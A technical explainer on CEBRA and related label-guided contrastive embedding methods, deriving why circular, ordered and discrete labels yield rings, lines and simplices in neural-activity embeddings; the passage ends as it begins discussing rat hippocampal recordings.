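# Label-guided contrastive embeddings and the shape of the label

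## What is a label-guided contrastive embedding, and how does it choose its pairs?

A label-guided contrastive embedding is a low-dimensional picture of a network's activity in which moments with similar labels lie close together. The network can be a brain or an artificial neural network, and the label is anything researchers recorded alongside its activity, such as an animal's position or head direction. The picture tends to be a ring if the label is an angle, and a line if the label is an ordered quantity such as distance along a track.

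CEBRA is the best-known method for making such pictures. Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023) introduced it in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*. According to its package page, the name stands for "Consistent EmBeddings of high-dimensional Recordings using Auxiliary variables". CEBRA was first used on data from animal brains, but it does not require brain data. Gilardini, Ma and Nazarpour (2026) ran it on electrical signals from forearm muscles in *KinEMbed*.

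### From activity to picture

A label-guided contrastive embedding starts from a table of activations, the numbers that a network's units take at one moment. For a brain recording, each row holds the activity of all the recorded neurons in one short time bin. One of CEBRA's main test cases is a set of recordings from four rats running along a 1.6-metre track. Each bin lasted 25 milliseconds, and the electrodes picked up between 48 and 120 neurons per rat. Each bin is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, which is too many dimensions to plot.

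Researchers still want to plot it because they suspect that far fewer dimensions matter. In *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the field's working assumption that a small number of latent variables, which nobody measures directly, drive the activity of the whole population. Jensen, Kao and colleagues name head direction, spatial location and upcoming movements as typical candidates. If two or three such variables govern a hundred neurons, a plot in two or three dimensions could show how the population moves from state to state and whether its path forms a closed loop. A low-dimensional version also helps with comparing animals, since the electrodes record different neurons in each one, and with decoding, or predicting the label from the activity.

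Older tools make such drawings without any label. Principal component analysis keeps the straight directions along which the activations vary most. The nonlinear methods t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep neighbouring points close together. Schneider and colleagues objected that t-SNE and UMAP ignore time, even though every neural recording includes it, and that the resulting pictures differ too much between animals and between runs. They wanted a method that could use time and behaviour explicitly and consistently produce nearly the same picture.

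In CEBRA, a neural network called the encoder computes the embedding, which is the set of points in the picture, from the activations. For the rat data, the encoder was a five-layer convolutional network that read ten consecutive bins, a quarter of a second of activity, and returned one point. For artificial test data, it was an ordinary four-layer network that read a single bin. The last layer returns as many numbers as the embedding has dimensions, usually three if the aim is a plot.

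The auxiliary label, the variable recorded alongside the activations, only decides which bins the training pulls together. Gilardini and colleagues call it a "sampling oracle". The encoder never receives the label, so after training it can embed new activations without one. The general framework would also let a user feed the label to the encoder, but Schneider and colleagues gave theirs only neural activity.

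### The loss

Contrastive training works by comparison. Each step takes a reference sample, a positive sample that should land near it, and a number of negative samples that should land farther away. The loss that CEBRA minimises is a version of InfoNCE:

L = average of ( −ψ(x, y₊) + log Σᵢ exp ψ(x, yᵢ) ), where ψ(x, y) = φ(f(x), f(y)) / τ

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the reference sample, the activations in one randomly chosen bin.
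- y₊ is the positive sample. The sampler draws it from a distribution p(y | x), which in the label-guided mode depends on the label of x.
- y₁ to yₙ are the n negative samples, which come from a second distribution, q(y | x).
- f is the encoder, so f(x) is the point that represents x in the embedding.
- φ is a similarity, a number that grows as two points get closer and that has an upper limit.
- τ is the temperature, a constant that divides every similarity.

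The average runs over many random draws of x, y₊ and the negatives. The first term falls when the positive moves towards the reference, and the second falls when the negatives move away. Schneider and colleagues describe the objective as a classification problem in which the true positive must be picked out from among the negatives, given the reference. In CEBRA the sum contains only the negatives, whereas many versions of InfoNCE, including the one Gilardini and colleagues use for their own method, also include the positive in the sum.

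Suppose a reference has one positive with similarity 0.8 and two negatives with similarities 0.9 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the loss is −0.8 + log(e^0.9 + e^0), or about 0.44. The first negative is closer to the reference than the positive is, which is the kind of mistake that training corrects. If the encoder changes so that this negative's similarity drops to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.17.

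CEBRA offers two similarity measures. The default is cosine similarity, where the encoder's outputs always have length one and φ is the dot product of two outputs. It equals 1 for identical points, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Because the outputs have length one, they all lie on a sphere, so even a "line" in the embedding has to be a curved arc. The alternative is the negative squared Euclidean distance, φ(a, b) = −‖a − b‖², which lets the points lie anywhere.

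The temperature controls how the push is divided among the negatives. In the example above, at a temperature of 1, the negative at 0.9 receives 71 per cent of the total push and the one at 0 receives 29 per cent. At a temperature of 0.1, the nearer negative receives more than 99.9 per cent. A low temperature therefore focuses training on the negatives closest to the reference, which spreads crowded points out. CEBRA's default temperature is 1. Its user guide reports that values around 0.1 give a more dispersed embedding, that values above 1 give a more concentrated one, and that no other setting changes the embedding's appearance as much.

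The formula has no term for a label, a ring or a line. These can enter only through p and q, and the arrangement of points that minimises the loss depends on how much more likely each sample is as a positive than as a negative.

### Three modes

CEBRA has three modes, which differ in how they choose the positive. CEBRA-Time uses no label and takes the activity a fixed number of bins after the reference as the positive. CEBRA-Behaviour chooses the positive by its label. CEBRA-Hybrid trains with both losses at once. In the five-dimensional hybrid embedding of the rat data, behaviour and time together shaped the first three dimensions, and time alone shaped the other two.

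The software runs CEBRA-Time if the user passes only activations, and CEBRA-Behaviour if the user also passes a label. However, the guide notes that training falls back to the time-based mode if the label's type does not match the sampling rule the user asked for. A user who misses this could think an embedding is label-guided when training did not use the label.

The guide recommends starting with CEBRA-Time to see what structure appears, then trying CEBRA-Behaviour with many different labels to find which ones account for it. Other researchers treat the mode as a setting to tune. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of recordings from many brain regions, selected the mode for each task and session by its score on validation data. The behaviour mode often hurt performance on tasks that concern a whole sequence, while the hybrid mode tended to do better on frame-by-frame prediction.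 Selecting by validation score is a sensible way to choose a decoder, but it gives little evidence about which mode produces the most accurate embedding.

### How the label picks a positive

The reference is a random bin. What happens next depends on the type of label.

A discrete label takes one of a few separate values, such as a left or right turn. The sampler draws one bin, with equal probability, from those with the same value as the reference.

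A continuous label, such as position or running speed, needs more work, because two bins almost never share exactly the same value. The rule that the software calls "time_delta" goes like this:

1. Fix a time offset of Δ bins and collect every change of the label over that interval anywhere in the recording. This gives a set D of differences c(t + Δ) − c(t).
2. Draw one difference d from D at random.
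3. Add it to the label c of the reference, which gives a target value c + d.
4. Search the whole recording for the bin whose label lies nearest to c + d. That bin is the positive.

Adding d makes a positive differ from its reference by about as much as the label actually changes in Δ bins. The random step also keeps the sampler from choosing the same partner repeatedly, as *OmniMouse* (2026), a study of large models of mouse brain activity, points out. *OmniMouse* describes the step slightly differently, with the target taken from a random moment in a time window around the reference. According to CEBRA's documentation, the difference can come from any part of the recording, so a sprint in the first minute may set the step for a reference in the last minute.

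The search in step 4 ignores time. If a rat passes the middle of the track at minute two and again at minute thirty, bins from the two passes can be paired, even if the rest of its brain activity has changed a lot in between.

A second rule, "delta", draws the target from a Gaussian distribution centred on the reference's label, without using the set D. The user fixes the width of the Gaussian in advance, and the documentation gives a default of 0.1 in the label's units. If the label has several components, the same width applies to all of them.

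When there is one continuous label and one discrete label, the sampler first discards every bin whose discrete value differs from the reference's, then picks the remaining bin whose continuous value is nearest to c + d. The supplement to *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* gives an example with the rats. The continuous label is position on the track and the discrete label is running direction, so the positive is the bin nearest to the shifted position among those where the rat was running in the same direction.

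By default, the sampler draws negatives at random from the entire dataset, regardless of label. With a batch size of 512, which Schneider and colleagues used, each reference is compared with its one positive and all 512 negatives in the batch.

Some of those negatives will have almost the same label as the reference, but the loss still pushes them away. Gilardini and colleagues call this the false-negative problem. They tried to fix it, for their own related method, with a variant of the loss that accounts for how close each negative's label is to the reference's. The variant scored an R² of 0.629, against 0.634 for the plain loss, so the problem seems to have been mild in that setting. This is probably because near-identical labels appear far more often among the positives than among the negatives, so the loss pulls samples with such labels together more than it pushes them apart.

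### An example with six bins

The table below shows an invented recording of two neurons in an animal that turns steadily on the spot. The heading is in radians and resets to 0 at 2π (about 6.28). A light in the room is either on or off.

| Bin | Spikes of neurons A and B | Heading | (cos, sin) of heading | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 4 | 4.0 | (−0.65, −0.76) | on |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 5.0 | (0.28, −0.96) | off |
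| 3 | 4, 1 | 6.0 | (0.96, −0.28) | on |
| 4 | 5, 0 | 0.6 | (0.83, 0.56) | on |
| 5 | 3, 0 | 1.6 | (−0.03, 1.00) | off |
| 6 | 1, 2 | 2.8 | (−0.94, 0.33) | off |

If bin 1 is the reference and the light is a discrete label, the positive is bin 1, 3 or 4, each with probability 1/3.

With the heading as a continuous label and an offset of one bin, the set D contains the five changes 1.0, 1.0, −5.4, 1.0 and 1.2. If the draw is d = 1.2, the target is 4.0 + 1.2 = 5.2. The nearest heading in the table is 5.0, so bin 2 becomes the positive. A draw of 1.0 also selects bin 2.

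When both labels are used with the same draw of 1.2, bin 2 is excluded because its light is off. Of the bins with the light on, bin 3 is 0.8 from the target, bin 1 is 1.2 away and bin 4 is 4.6 away, so bin 3 is the positive.

The "delta" rule with a width of 0.1 would nearly always return bin 1 itself, because no other heading is near 4.0. In a real recording with thousands of bins, it would return another moment when the animal faced almost the same way.

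None of these steps used the spike counts, so rearranging the second column would not change which pairs are chosen. The same is true of the real software. CEBRA's *Distributions* page describes the sampling code as "fully agnostic to the actual signal to be analysed".

### How to write down an angle

Since the sampler judges nearness by the numbers it receives, the way a user writes the label down matters. Angles show this best.

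Suppose the reference is bin 3, with a heading of 6.0. Its nearest neighbour in the room is bin 4, because the animal turned only 0.88 radians between the two, compared with 1.0 between bins 2 and 3. But as raw numbers, their headings of 6.0 and 0.6 are 5.4 apart, almost the largest difference two headings can have. A draw of 1.0 gives a target of 7.0, and the nearest heading to that is 6.0, which is bin 3 itself. A draw of 1.2 also selects bin 3, because no bin has a heading above 6.0.

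The remaining draw, −5.4, is the jump in the raw number when the animal passes zero. It correctly takes bin 3 to bin 4, but it also takes every other reference there, including bin 1, which faces almost the opposite way from bin 4. Bin 1's heading is 4.0, and 4.0 − 5.4 is −1.4, to which the nearest heading is bin 4's 0.6. So this draw gives the encoder no information about which headings are neighbours. Pairing by an angle entered as a raw number from 0 to 2π therefore treats the angle as a line with two ends and adds some stray pairs.

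If the same angle is entered as two numbers, its cosine and sine, each heading becomes a point on a circle, which has no gap at zero and no ends. The distance from bin 3 to bin 4 is 0.85, compared with 0.96 from bin 3 to bin 2. Of the five possible draws, three now lead from bin 3 to bin 4, one to bin 2 and one back to bin 3.

In this form, a difference that follows the circle at one heading points off it at another. If the animal turned by a small angle ε at heading θ′, and the sampler adds that step at heading θ, only the part along the circle changes the heading, by roughly ε·cos(θ − θ′). The positive can therefore lie anywhere from ε behind the reference to ε ahead of it, even if the animal only ever turned left. This does no harm when the aim is to join neighbours.

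An angle can also be entered as a discrete label, as Schneider and colleagues did for a monkey that reached in eight directions. The discrete rule treats no two directions as closer than any others, so the pairs contain no information that 45 degrees lies between 0 and 90. In the software, the data type can determine which rule applies. Days of the week entered as a one-dimensional list of whole numbers are treated as discrete, with no order. Entered as decimal numbers in a continuous label, they form a line with Monday and Sunday at its two ends. Entered as cosine and sine, they form a circle.

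A label that ranges from 0 to 2π isn't necessarily circular. In the artificial data on which Schneider and colleagues first tested CEBRA, the label c was a raw number in that range, but the hidden variable behind the simulated neurons followed the curve (c, 2 sin c). That curve is an open wave whose ends lie far apart, so a label with two ends was the right choice.

The scale of each label component matters for the same reason. The label for the rat recordings consisted of position and two indicators, each 0 or 1, for running left and running right. Turning round changes both indicators, which adds a distance of √2, about 1.4. If position is in metres, that is nearly the length of the track, so a bin with the wrong direction will hardly ever be the nearest. If position is in centimetres, 1.4 is a small distance, and a stretch of track with few recorded bins could produce pairs in which the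 rat runs in opposite directions. CEBRA's documentation advises users to put all components in the same range and make them independent of one another.

### The label chooses the pairs

The choice of pairs also determines what the embedding leaves out. Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge (2025) showed this in *Equivariance by Contrast* with artificial samples. Each sample combined one of 100 identities with a direction in three-dimensional space, and a random network mixed the two into 50 numbers. The two samples in a pair had the same identity, but their directions differed by a rotation. After ordinary InfoNCE training, a simple classifier could read the identity from the embedding with 98.9 per cent accuracy, but linear regression recovered nothing of the direction (R² of 0). The direction was still present in the data, since their own method, which infers the rotation from other pairs and applies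 it before comparing, recovered the direction with an R² of 99.7 per cent.

In CEBRA-Behaviour with heading as the label, the two bins in a positive pair match in heading but may differ in everything else. Running speed, arousal and the slow drift of a long recording do little to distinguish positives from negatives, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to preserve them, even if they account for most of the neural activity. Kong and colleagues say that behaviour-guided methods assign "zero utility" to any state that does not align with behaviour.

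The CEBRA paper's supplement states that, in the label-guided mode, the distributions used to sample pairs need not have any connection to the process that generated the data. A researcher imposes a neighbourhood relation on the activity and checks how well the encoder can satisfy it. The paper presents this as a way to test hypotheses about what a brain area represents, and interprets the loop in its rat embeddings as consistent with what is known about the hippocampus.

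The neighbourhood relation already has a shape, regardless of what the neurons do. When heading is entered as cosine and sine, the pairs link each heading to the next in a full circle. The encoder receives only the activations, so it can put the points in that order only if something in the activations varies with heading. If the result is a ring, it is therefore unclear whether the ring reflects the shape of the activity or the shape of the label.

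## Why does a circular label give a ring and an ordered label a line?

A circular label gives a ring because a ring is the arrangement of points with the lowest possible loss when pairs are chosen by angle. When pairs are chosen by an ordered quantity, the arrangement with the lowest loss is a straight segment. Both results follow from a few lines of algebra, which assume an idealised sampler and an encoder flexible enough to put every point wherever the loss is lowest. Real training departs from both assumptions, and some of the departures are visible in the picture.

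### The best similarity for each pair

CEBRA's loss compares a reference x with a positive drawn from p(y | x) and with negatives drawn from q(y | x). As the number of negatives grows without limit, and apart from a constant that depends only on that number, the loss for one reference becomes

log ∫ q(y | x) exp ψ(x, y) dy − ∫ p(y | x) ψ(x, y) dy

where ψ is again the similarity divided by the temperature. Schneider and colleagues find the ψ that minimises this expression in their Proposition 1.

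Suppose for a moment that ψ could take any value for any pair. Raising ψ slightly for one candidate y increases the first term in proportion to q(y | x) exp ψ(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the integral inside the logarithm. It also increases the integral that the loss subtracts, in proportion to p(y | x). At the minimum these two effects cancel, so p(y | x) = q(y | x) exp ψ(x, y) / Z(x). Taking logarithms gives

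ψ*(x, y) = log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] + C(x)

C(x) can be any number that depends only on the reference, because adding the same amount to all of a reference's similarities changes both terms of the loss equally. The loss is convex in ψ, so it has no other minima.

For example, suppose a reference has three candidates. The sampler draws them as positives with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and as negatives with probability 1/3 each. The ratios of positive to negative probability are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and their logarithms are 0.59, −0.11 and −1.20. At the optimum, ψ is therefore 0.69 higher for the most likely positive than for the second most likely, and 1.79 higher than for the least likely.

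If the activations determine the label exactly, the ratio in the label-guided mode simplifies to p(c′ | c) / q(c′), where c is the label of x and c′ is the label of y. The sampler is equally likely to pick any sample with label c′, so everything except the label cancels. If the activations determine the label only roughly, the ratio becomes an average over the labels each sample might have, which blurs it.

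The optimum thus fixes a similarity for every pair of labels, up to C(x). The encoder can reach this optimum only if some set of points in the embedding has exactly those similarities.

### A circular label

For an angle θ, the natural bell-shaped density is the von Mises distribution:

p(θ′ | θ) = exp(κ cos(θ′ − θ)) / (2π I₀(κ))

The concentration κ is large when positives stay close to the reference, and I₀(κ) is a constant that makes the density integrate to 1. If the negatives are uniform over the circle, their density is 1/(2π), and Proposition 1 gives

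ψ* = κ cos(θ − θ′) + constant

If each sample is placed on the unit circle at (cos θ, sin θ), the dot product of two points is cos θ cos θ′ + sin θ sin θ′, which equals cos(θ − θ′). CEBRA divides this by the temperature τ, so the embedding's similarity is cos(θ − θ′)/τ. This similarity matches the optimum exactly when τ = 1/κ, a condition that Schneider and colleagues also derive for unit vectors in higher dimensions.

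Dot products determine a set of points up to rotation and reflection, so every optimal embedding at this temperature is the same ring up to those changes. The ring's starting point and the direction in which the angle increases, clockwise or anticlockwise, have no meaning.

If the temperature is lower than 1/κ, the ring shrinks. Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026), in *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning*, prove a general version of this. In three dimensions, the optimal points are

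(√(τκ) cos θ, √(τκ) sin θ, √(1 − τκ))

These vectors still have length one, and their dot products are τκ cos(θ − θ′) plus a constant, which C(x) absorbs. The ring is now like a circle of latitude away from the equator on a globe. With κ = 4 and a temperature of τ = 0.1, its radius is about 0.63. There is no exact solution for temperatures above 1/κ, because the dot products would have to vary by more than unit vectors allow.

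CEBRA's other similarity, the negative squared distance, also gives a ring. Two points on a circle of radius r have a squared distance of 2r² − 2r² cos(θ − θ′), so the match is exact when r = √(τκ/2). Because the radius can vary, an exact match is possible at any temperature.

### An ordered label

For an ordered quantity such as position on a track, let the sampler draw positives from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ around the reference's label c, and let the negatives be uniform along the track. The optimum is then

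ψ* = −(c − c′)² / (2σ²) + C(x)

Near the ends of the track, part of the Gaussian falls outside it, so the sampler rescales the rest. The scaling factor depends only on the reference, so it becomes part of C(x).

With the negative squared distance as the similarity, the embedding's value is −‖f(x) − f(y)‖²/τ. Equating the two gives

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ = √(τ/2) · |c − c′| / σ

Every distance in the embedding is a fixed multiple of the distance between the corresponding labels. For three positions in order, the distance from the first to the last therefore equals the sum of the two shorter distances. This is possible only if the three points lie on a straight line, so the embedding is a straight segment. For a 1.6-metre track with σ = 0.1 metres and a temperature of 1, the segment is about 11.3 units long. At a temperature of 0.1, it is still straight but only about 3.6 units long.

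Under cosine similarity, CEBRA's default, all points lie on a sphere, so the segment has to bend into an arc. If the angle along the arc grows by ω radians per metre, the similarity is cos(ω(c − c′)), which is roughly 1 − ω²(c − c′)²/2 for nearby positions. This matches the optimum for nearby pairs when ω = √τ/σ. At a temperature of 0.01, the 1.6-metre track becomes an arc of 1.6 radians, about a quarter of a circle. The similarity of distant pairs differs from the optimum, but this barely affects the loss because the sampler almost never draws them as positives.

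At a temperature of 1, the same formula gives 16 radians, more than two and a half turns. An arc that long would overlap itself and put unrelated positions in the same place, so the best arc is shorter. It can still be almost a ring, because the repulsion between negatives spreads the points around the circle until the two ends of the track nearly meet. In a two-dimensional embedding with these settings, the loss is about −0.44 for an arc covering half the circle and about −0.69 for one covering 324 degrees. When a label with two ends produces such a nearly closed curve, the gap is the only sign that the label isn't circular.

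### The general result

Schneider and colleagues cover both cases in Proposition 7, which makes these assumptions:

- The activations are a function g′(c, v) of the label c and of everything else that affects them, v. The function is injective, which means that two different combinations of c and v never produce the same activations.
- The label lies on a sphere (a circle is the simplest case) if the similarity is a dot product. It lies in a convex body, such as an interval or a filled rectangle, if the similarity is a negative distance.
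- The sampler draws positives with a density proportional to exp φ(c, c̃), where c̃ is the reference's label. The density therefore has the same form as the similarity used in the embedding.
- The labels are uniformly distributed in the data, and so are those of the negatives.
- The encoder reaches the minimum of the loss.

Under these assumptions, the embedding equals the label up to an affine map, which can shift, rotate, reflect, stretch or shear the label. An invertible affine map turns a segment into another segment and a circle into a circle or an ellipse, so a ring cannot become a line.

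The proof relies on two theorems from *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's setting, an unknown injective function turns hidden variables into observations, and the encoder receives only the observations. The paper first shows that, with many negatives, the loss becomes a cross-entropy between the true distribution of positives around a reference and the distribution that the embedding implies. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions agree. If they have the same form, an embedding that minimizes the loss must preserve all dot products or distances between the hidden variables, so it must be a linear or affine map of those variables.

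Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) developed an earlier form of this approach in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*. Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) is the problem of recovering independent hidden variables after an unknown nonlinear function has mixed them. Without further information, the problem has far too many solutions. Their method adds an auxiliary variable, such as time, a class label or a stimulus, that changes the distribution of each hidden variable. A network then learns to distinguish real pairs of data and auxiliary variable from pairs in which the auxiliary variable has been shuffled. If the auxiliary variable affects the hidden variables in sufficiently diverse ways, the network recovers each of them up to an invertible rescaling. For simpler distributions, it recovers certain functions of them, the sufficient statistics,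 up to a linear map.

Hyvärinen and colleagues use the auxiliary variable to find hidden variables that nobody has measured. They warn against using a deterministic function of the data as the auxiliary variable, because this can break the independence that their theorems need. Proposition 7 assumes such a function, since injectivity means that the activations determine the label. It recovers the label itself rather than a hidden variable.

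CEBRA-Time is closer to the original idea, because its positives depend on how the brain's hidden state changes over time, and the corresponding result, Proposition 6, concerns that hidden state. In CEBRA-Behaviour, the user chooses the distribution of positives. Schneider and colleagues point out that the user can therefore always set up the sampling so that the proposition holds and training recovers the label. So the guarantee is that users get back a variable they already had. The only requirement on the activations is that they determine the label, with no condition on the distances between them.

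### When density and similarity do not match

Proposition 7 needs the sampler's density to have the same form as the embedding's similarity, and in practice it rarely does. For a circular label, Fourier series show what happens. If the positives depend only on the difference Δ = θ − θ′, symmetrically in both directions, the optimum can be written as

ψ* = a₀ + a₁ cos Δ + a₂ cos 2Δ + a₃ cos 3Δ + …

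The von Mises density has only the a₁ term, so a plain ring fits it. Each further term, or harmonic, needs two more coordinates, such as √a₂ cos 2θ and √a₂ sin 2θ for the second. These two coordinates trace a circle twice while the label goes round once.

Some densities have no exact solution in any number of dimensions. The logarithm of a Gaussian in the angular difference, cut off at 180 degrees on either side, has harmonics in the proportions 1, −1/4, 1/9, −1/16 and so on. Dot products cannot produce harmonics with negative coefficients, so no set of points has these similarities. CEBRA's "time_delta" rule is a more extreme case. If the animal never turns more than a certain amount in the chosen time offset, the sampler draws almost no positives from beyond that range. The ratio there is practically zero, so its logarithm approaches minus infinity, but the cosine of two vectors cannot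 fall below −1.

A more common mismatch is between the temperature and how tightly the positives are paired. CEBRA's default temperature of 1 matches κ = 1, a very loose pairing in which the positives have a circular standard deviation of about 73 degrees. When an angle is entered as cosine and sine, the "delta" rule with its default width of 0.1 draws positives within about 6 degrees of the reference. That corresponds to κ of about 100 and a matching temperature of 0.01, so the default temperature is about a hundred times too high.

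In two dimensions, this mismatch does little harm, since the points have nowhere to go but round the circle. In three, the ring can lower its loss by bending. With a temperature of 1 and a spread of 0.1 radians, a flat ring round the equator has a loss of about −0.76. The curve

(0.79 cos θ + 0.21 cos 3θ, 0.79 sin θ − 0.21 sin 3θ, 0.82 sin 2θ)

which looks like the seam of a tennis ball, has a loss of about −0.82. It keeps neighbouring angles together almost as well and spreads the points over more of the sphere. It is still a closed loop with the label in order, but its waves come from the loss and the settings. They don't show that the brain treats some headings differently from others.

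Zimmermann and colleagues tested mismatches in simulations with ten-dimensional hidden variables and a random network that mixed them. They used linear regression to predict the hidden variables from the embedding. R² was 99.4 per cent when the assumptions held and 99.9 per cent when positives were ten times more concentrated than assumed. Other wrong densities gave similar scores. Mismatches seem much less harmful here than in the tennis-ball example, but these hidden variables already filled the sphere on which the encoder placed its points. Unlike a ring in a three-dimensional embedding, they left no spare dimension to bend into.

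The uniformity assumption matters more. When Zimmermann and colleagues concentrated the hidden variables more and more around one point, recovery held up at first, then fell sharply once the data as a whole were more concentrated than the positives around a reference. At that point, positives and negatives look alike. The same problem could arise if an animal faces one way for most of a session and the sampler's positives are spread widely.

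For ordered labels, a mismatch typically produces an arch. Expanding the square shows why, since −(c − c′)² = 2cc′ − c² − c′². Suppose the similarity is a plain dot product and the embeddings can have any length. The product 2cc′ needs one coordinate. C(x) absorbs −c², which depends only on the reference, but −c′² depends on the candidate, so it needs a second coordinate. Schneider and colleagues derive this for a setup with separate encoders for references and candidates. The candidates then lie along the parabola (c′, −c′²), even though the label has only one dimension.

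Statisticians knew such arches long before contrastive learning. Archaeologists saw them when they tried to put finds in chronological order, and psychologists call them the Guttman effect. In ecology, one survey of Belgium produced an "extraordinary horseshoe effect" that closely followed altitude. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explained the arches using 669 votes from 2005 in the US House of Representatives. They measured the distance between each pair of 401 members by how often the two disagreed. Before drawing a map, they replaced each distance d with 1 − exp(−d), which leaves small distances almost unchanged and compresses large ones. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

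A model in which the members stand at equal intervals along a line from left to right explains the pattern. The method recovers the straight line if every distance is accurate, but produces a horseshoe if only the short distances are. In the horseshoe, one coordinate follows the order and another separates the middle from the two ends, but both come from the same one-dimensional ordering. Contrastive training with narrow positives has a similar weakness, because the pairs give much information about which labels are neighbours and little about how far apart distant labels should be. The bend in an arch is therefore poor evidence for a second variable.

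Diaconis and colleagues also found that the most politically extreme members were slightly in from the tips of the horseshoes, so even the order along such a curve is least reliable at its ends.

### Labels without an order

Discrete labels give neither a ring nor a line, because the sampler treats all pairs of different classes alike. With K equally common classes, a sample from the reference's own class is K times as likely to be a positive as a negative, while a sample from any other class is never a positive. So each class attracts its own members and repels all other classes equally.

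*Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) derives the optimum for SupCon, a closely related loss that treats all samples of the same class in a batch as positives. If the classes are equally common and the encoder can produce any arrangement of points, the loss is lowest when each class collapses to a single point and these points form a regular simplex. A regular simplex is a set of points that are all equally far apart, such as two opposite points or the corners of an equilateral triangle or regular tetrahedron.

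The K unit vectors of a simplex centred on the origin add up to zero, and by symmetry every pair has the same cosine. The squared length of their sum is K plus K(K − 1) times that cosine. Since this must equal zero, the cosine is −1/(K − 1). A simplex with K points needs K − 1 dimensions.

Real encoders only approximate this. Graf and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten classes and found that the cosines between its class means were further from the predicted −1/9 than expected. They suspect the cause is the network's last layer, which outputs no negative numbers and so cannot produce negative cosines.

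The collapse also removes all differences within a class. In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) proved that a collapsed embedding can't be used to tell subclasses apart. They counteracted the collapse by spreading out the samples within each class and preserving more of each sample's detail, which improved subclass recognition by an average of 11.1 percentage points across five datasets.

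If the labels for the days of the week are seven classes, every pair of days has a cosine of −1/6, and the simplex needs six dimensions. If the labels are angles, with each day 2π/7 further round than the last, the cosine depends on how many days lie between the two. If the labels are decimal numbers compared by Euclidean similarity, the days form a line.

| Pair of days | Cosine, as seven classes | Cosine, as an angle | Distance on the line, in days |
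|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | −0.17 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Monday and Wednesday | −0.17 | −0.22 | 2 |
| Monday and Thursday | −0.17 | −0.90 | 3 |
| Monday and Sunday | −0.17 | 0.62 | 6 |

The simplex is a ring with two more harmonics added at equal strength, which is why the three different cosines in the table's angle column average −1/6, the cosine between any two points of the simplex. We can build it by giving each day six coordinates: the cosine and sine of its angle θ, of 2θ and of 3θ, all divided by √3. Plotting only the first two coordinates shows a perfect ring in calendar order, although all seven days are equally far apart in the full space. For any other order of the days, another plane shows a ring in that order, so a ring in a plane chosen to show one is weak evidence that the embedding is circular.

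An embedding with too few dimensions can also produce a ring. Seven classes that repel each other equally cannot form a simplex in two dimensions, so they spread out around the circle. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle, and the loss is the same for all of them. If the days still appear in calendar order, that order did not come from the label, which suggests that neighbouring days are close together in the activations.

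### Which label shapes an embedding can reproduce

Vock and colleagues bring the ring, the line and the simplex into one framework. They study a version of InfoNCE in which each pair of samples i and j has a weight w that states how similar their labels are. Drawing positives with probabilities proportional to the weights gives the same loss on average, so the weights play the part of CEBRA's sampler. If all weights are positive and symmetric, the loss is lowest when

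s(i, j) = log w(i, j) + constant

where s is the similarity in the embedding, already divided by any temperature. This closely resembles Proposition 1, except that symmetry makes the constant the same for every reference.

Writing the weight as exp(−d) turns training into a distance geometry problem, which means finding points whose pairwise distances match a given table. If the similarity is the negative squared distance, the squared distance between two points has to equal d, and if it is cosine similarity, the cosine has to equal 1 − τd. Such points do not always exist, and Vock and colleagues sort the common weightings by whether they do.

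| Weighting | Weight of a pair | Similarity in the embedding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | falls with the squared distance between labels | negative squared distance | consistent: the embedding copies the labels |
| X-CLR | rises with the cosine between labels | cosine | consistent if the embedding's temperature is no higher than the label's |
| Soft SupCon | 1 within a class, a small positive number between classes | cosine | consistent: all classes equally far apart |
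| SupCon | 1 within a class, 0 between classes | cosine | degenerate: the arrangement depends on class sizes |
| y-Aware | falls with the squared distance between labels | cosine | inconsistent, unless the labels lie on a sphere |

The consistent weightings also need an embedding with enough dimensions to represent the labels' shape. The solution is then unique up to rotation, reflection and, in the Euclidean case, a shift.

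SupCon is degenerate because a weight of 0 has no finite logarithm, and cosines cannot approach it because they cannot fall below −1. SupCon's lowest achievable loss therefore stays above the theoretical lower bound, and class sizes affect where the points end up, with rare classes moving closer together. If a dataset contains few Saturdays and Sundays, SupCon can place those two days nearer to each other than to the rest, which a reader could easily mistake for a learned concept of the weekend. The soft version avoids this problem because its optimum does not depend on class sizes.

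The y-Aware weighting resembles CEBRA's "delta" rule combined with its default cosine similarity, so the last row of the table matters most for CEBRA's users. An angle entered as cosine and sine lies on a circle, which counts as a sphere here. The squared distance between two such labels is 2 − 2 cos Δ, so Gaussian weights of width σ are proportional to exp(cos Δ / σ²). This is a von Mises density with κ = 1/σ², and a ring fits it if the temperature is low enough. Positions along a track do not lie on a sphere, so combining Gaussian weights with cosine similarity is inconsistent for them, and the straight line has to bend.

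Vock and colleagues showed the bending on images of handwritten digits, with pen-stroke thickness as an ordered label and a two-dimensional embedding. Cosine similarity forced the points onto a circle. When they switched to the negative squared distance and kept the same images and label, the embedding came close to the straight line of the label, with an R² of 0.85 after the best rotation, reflection and shift.

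## Does changing the label change the shape for the same recordings?

Yes, the embedding takes a different shape when researchers keep the recordings fixed and change the label or how the loss uses it. The recordings still limit the shape, because some labels produce little structure and some features of the embedding stay the same when the label changes.

### Position and direction in a rat

The simplest comparison uses recordings of 120 hippocampal neurons from one rat in the CEBRA paper. Schneider and colleagues trained three-dimensional embeddings on the same activity with three labels: position on the track, running direction, and both together.

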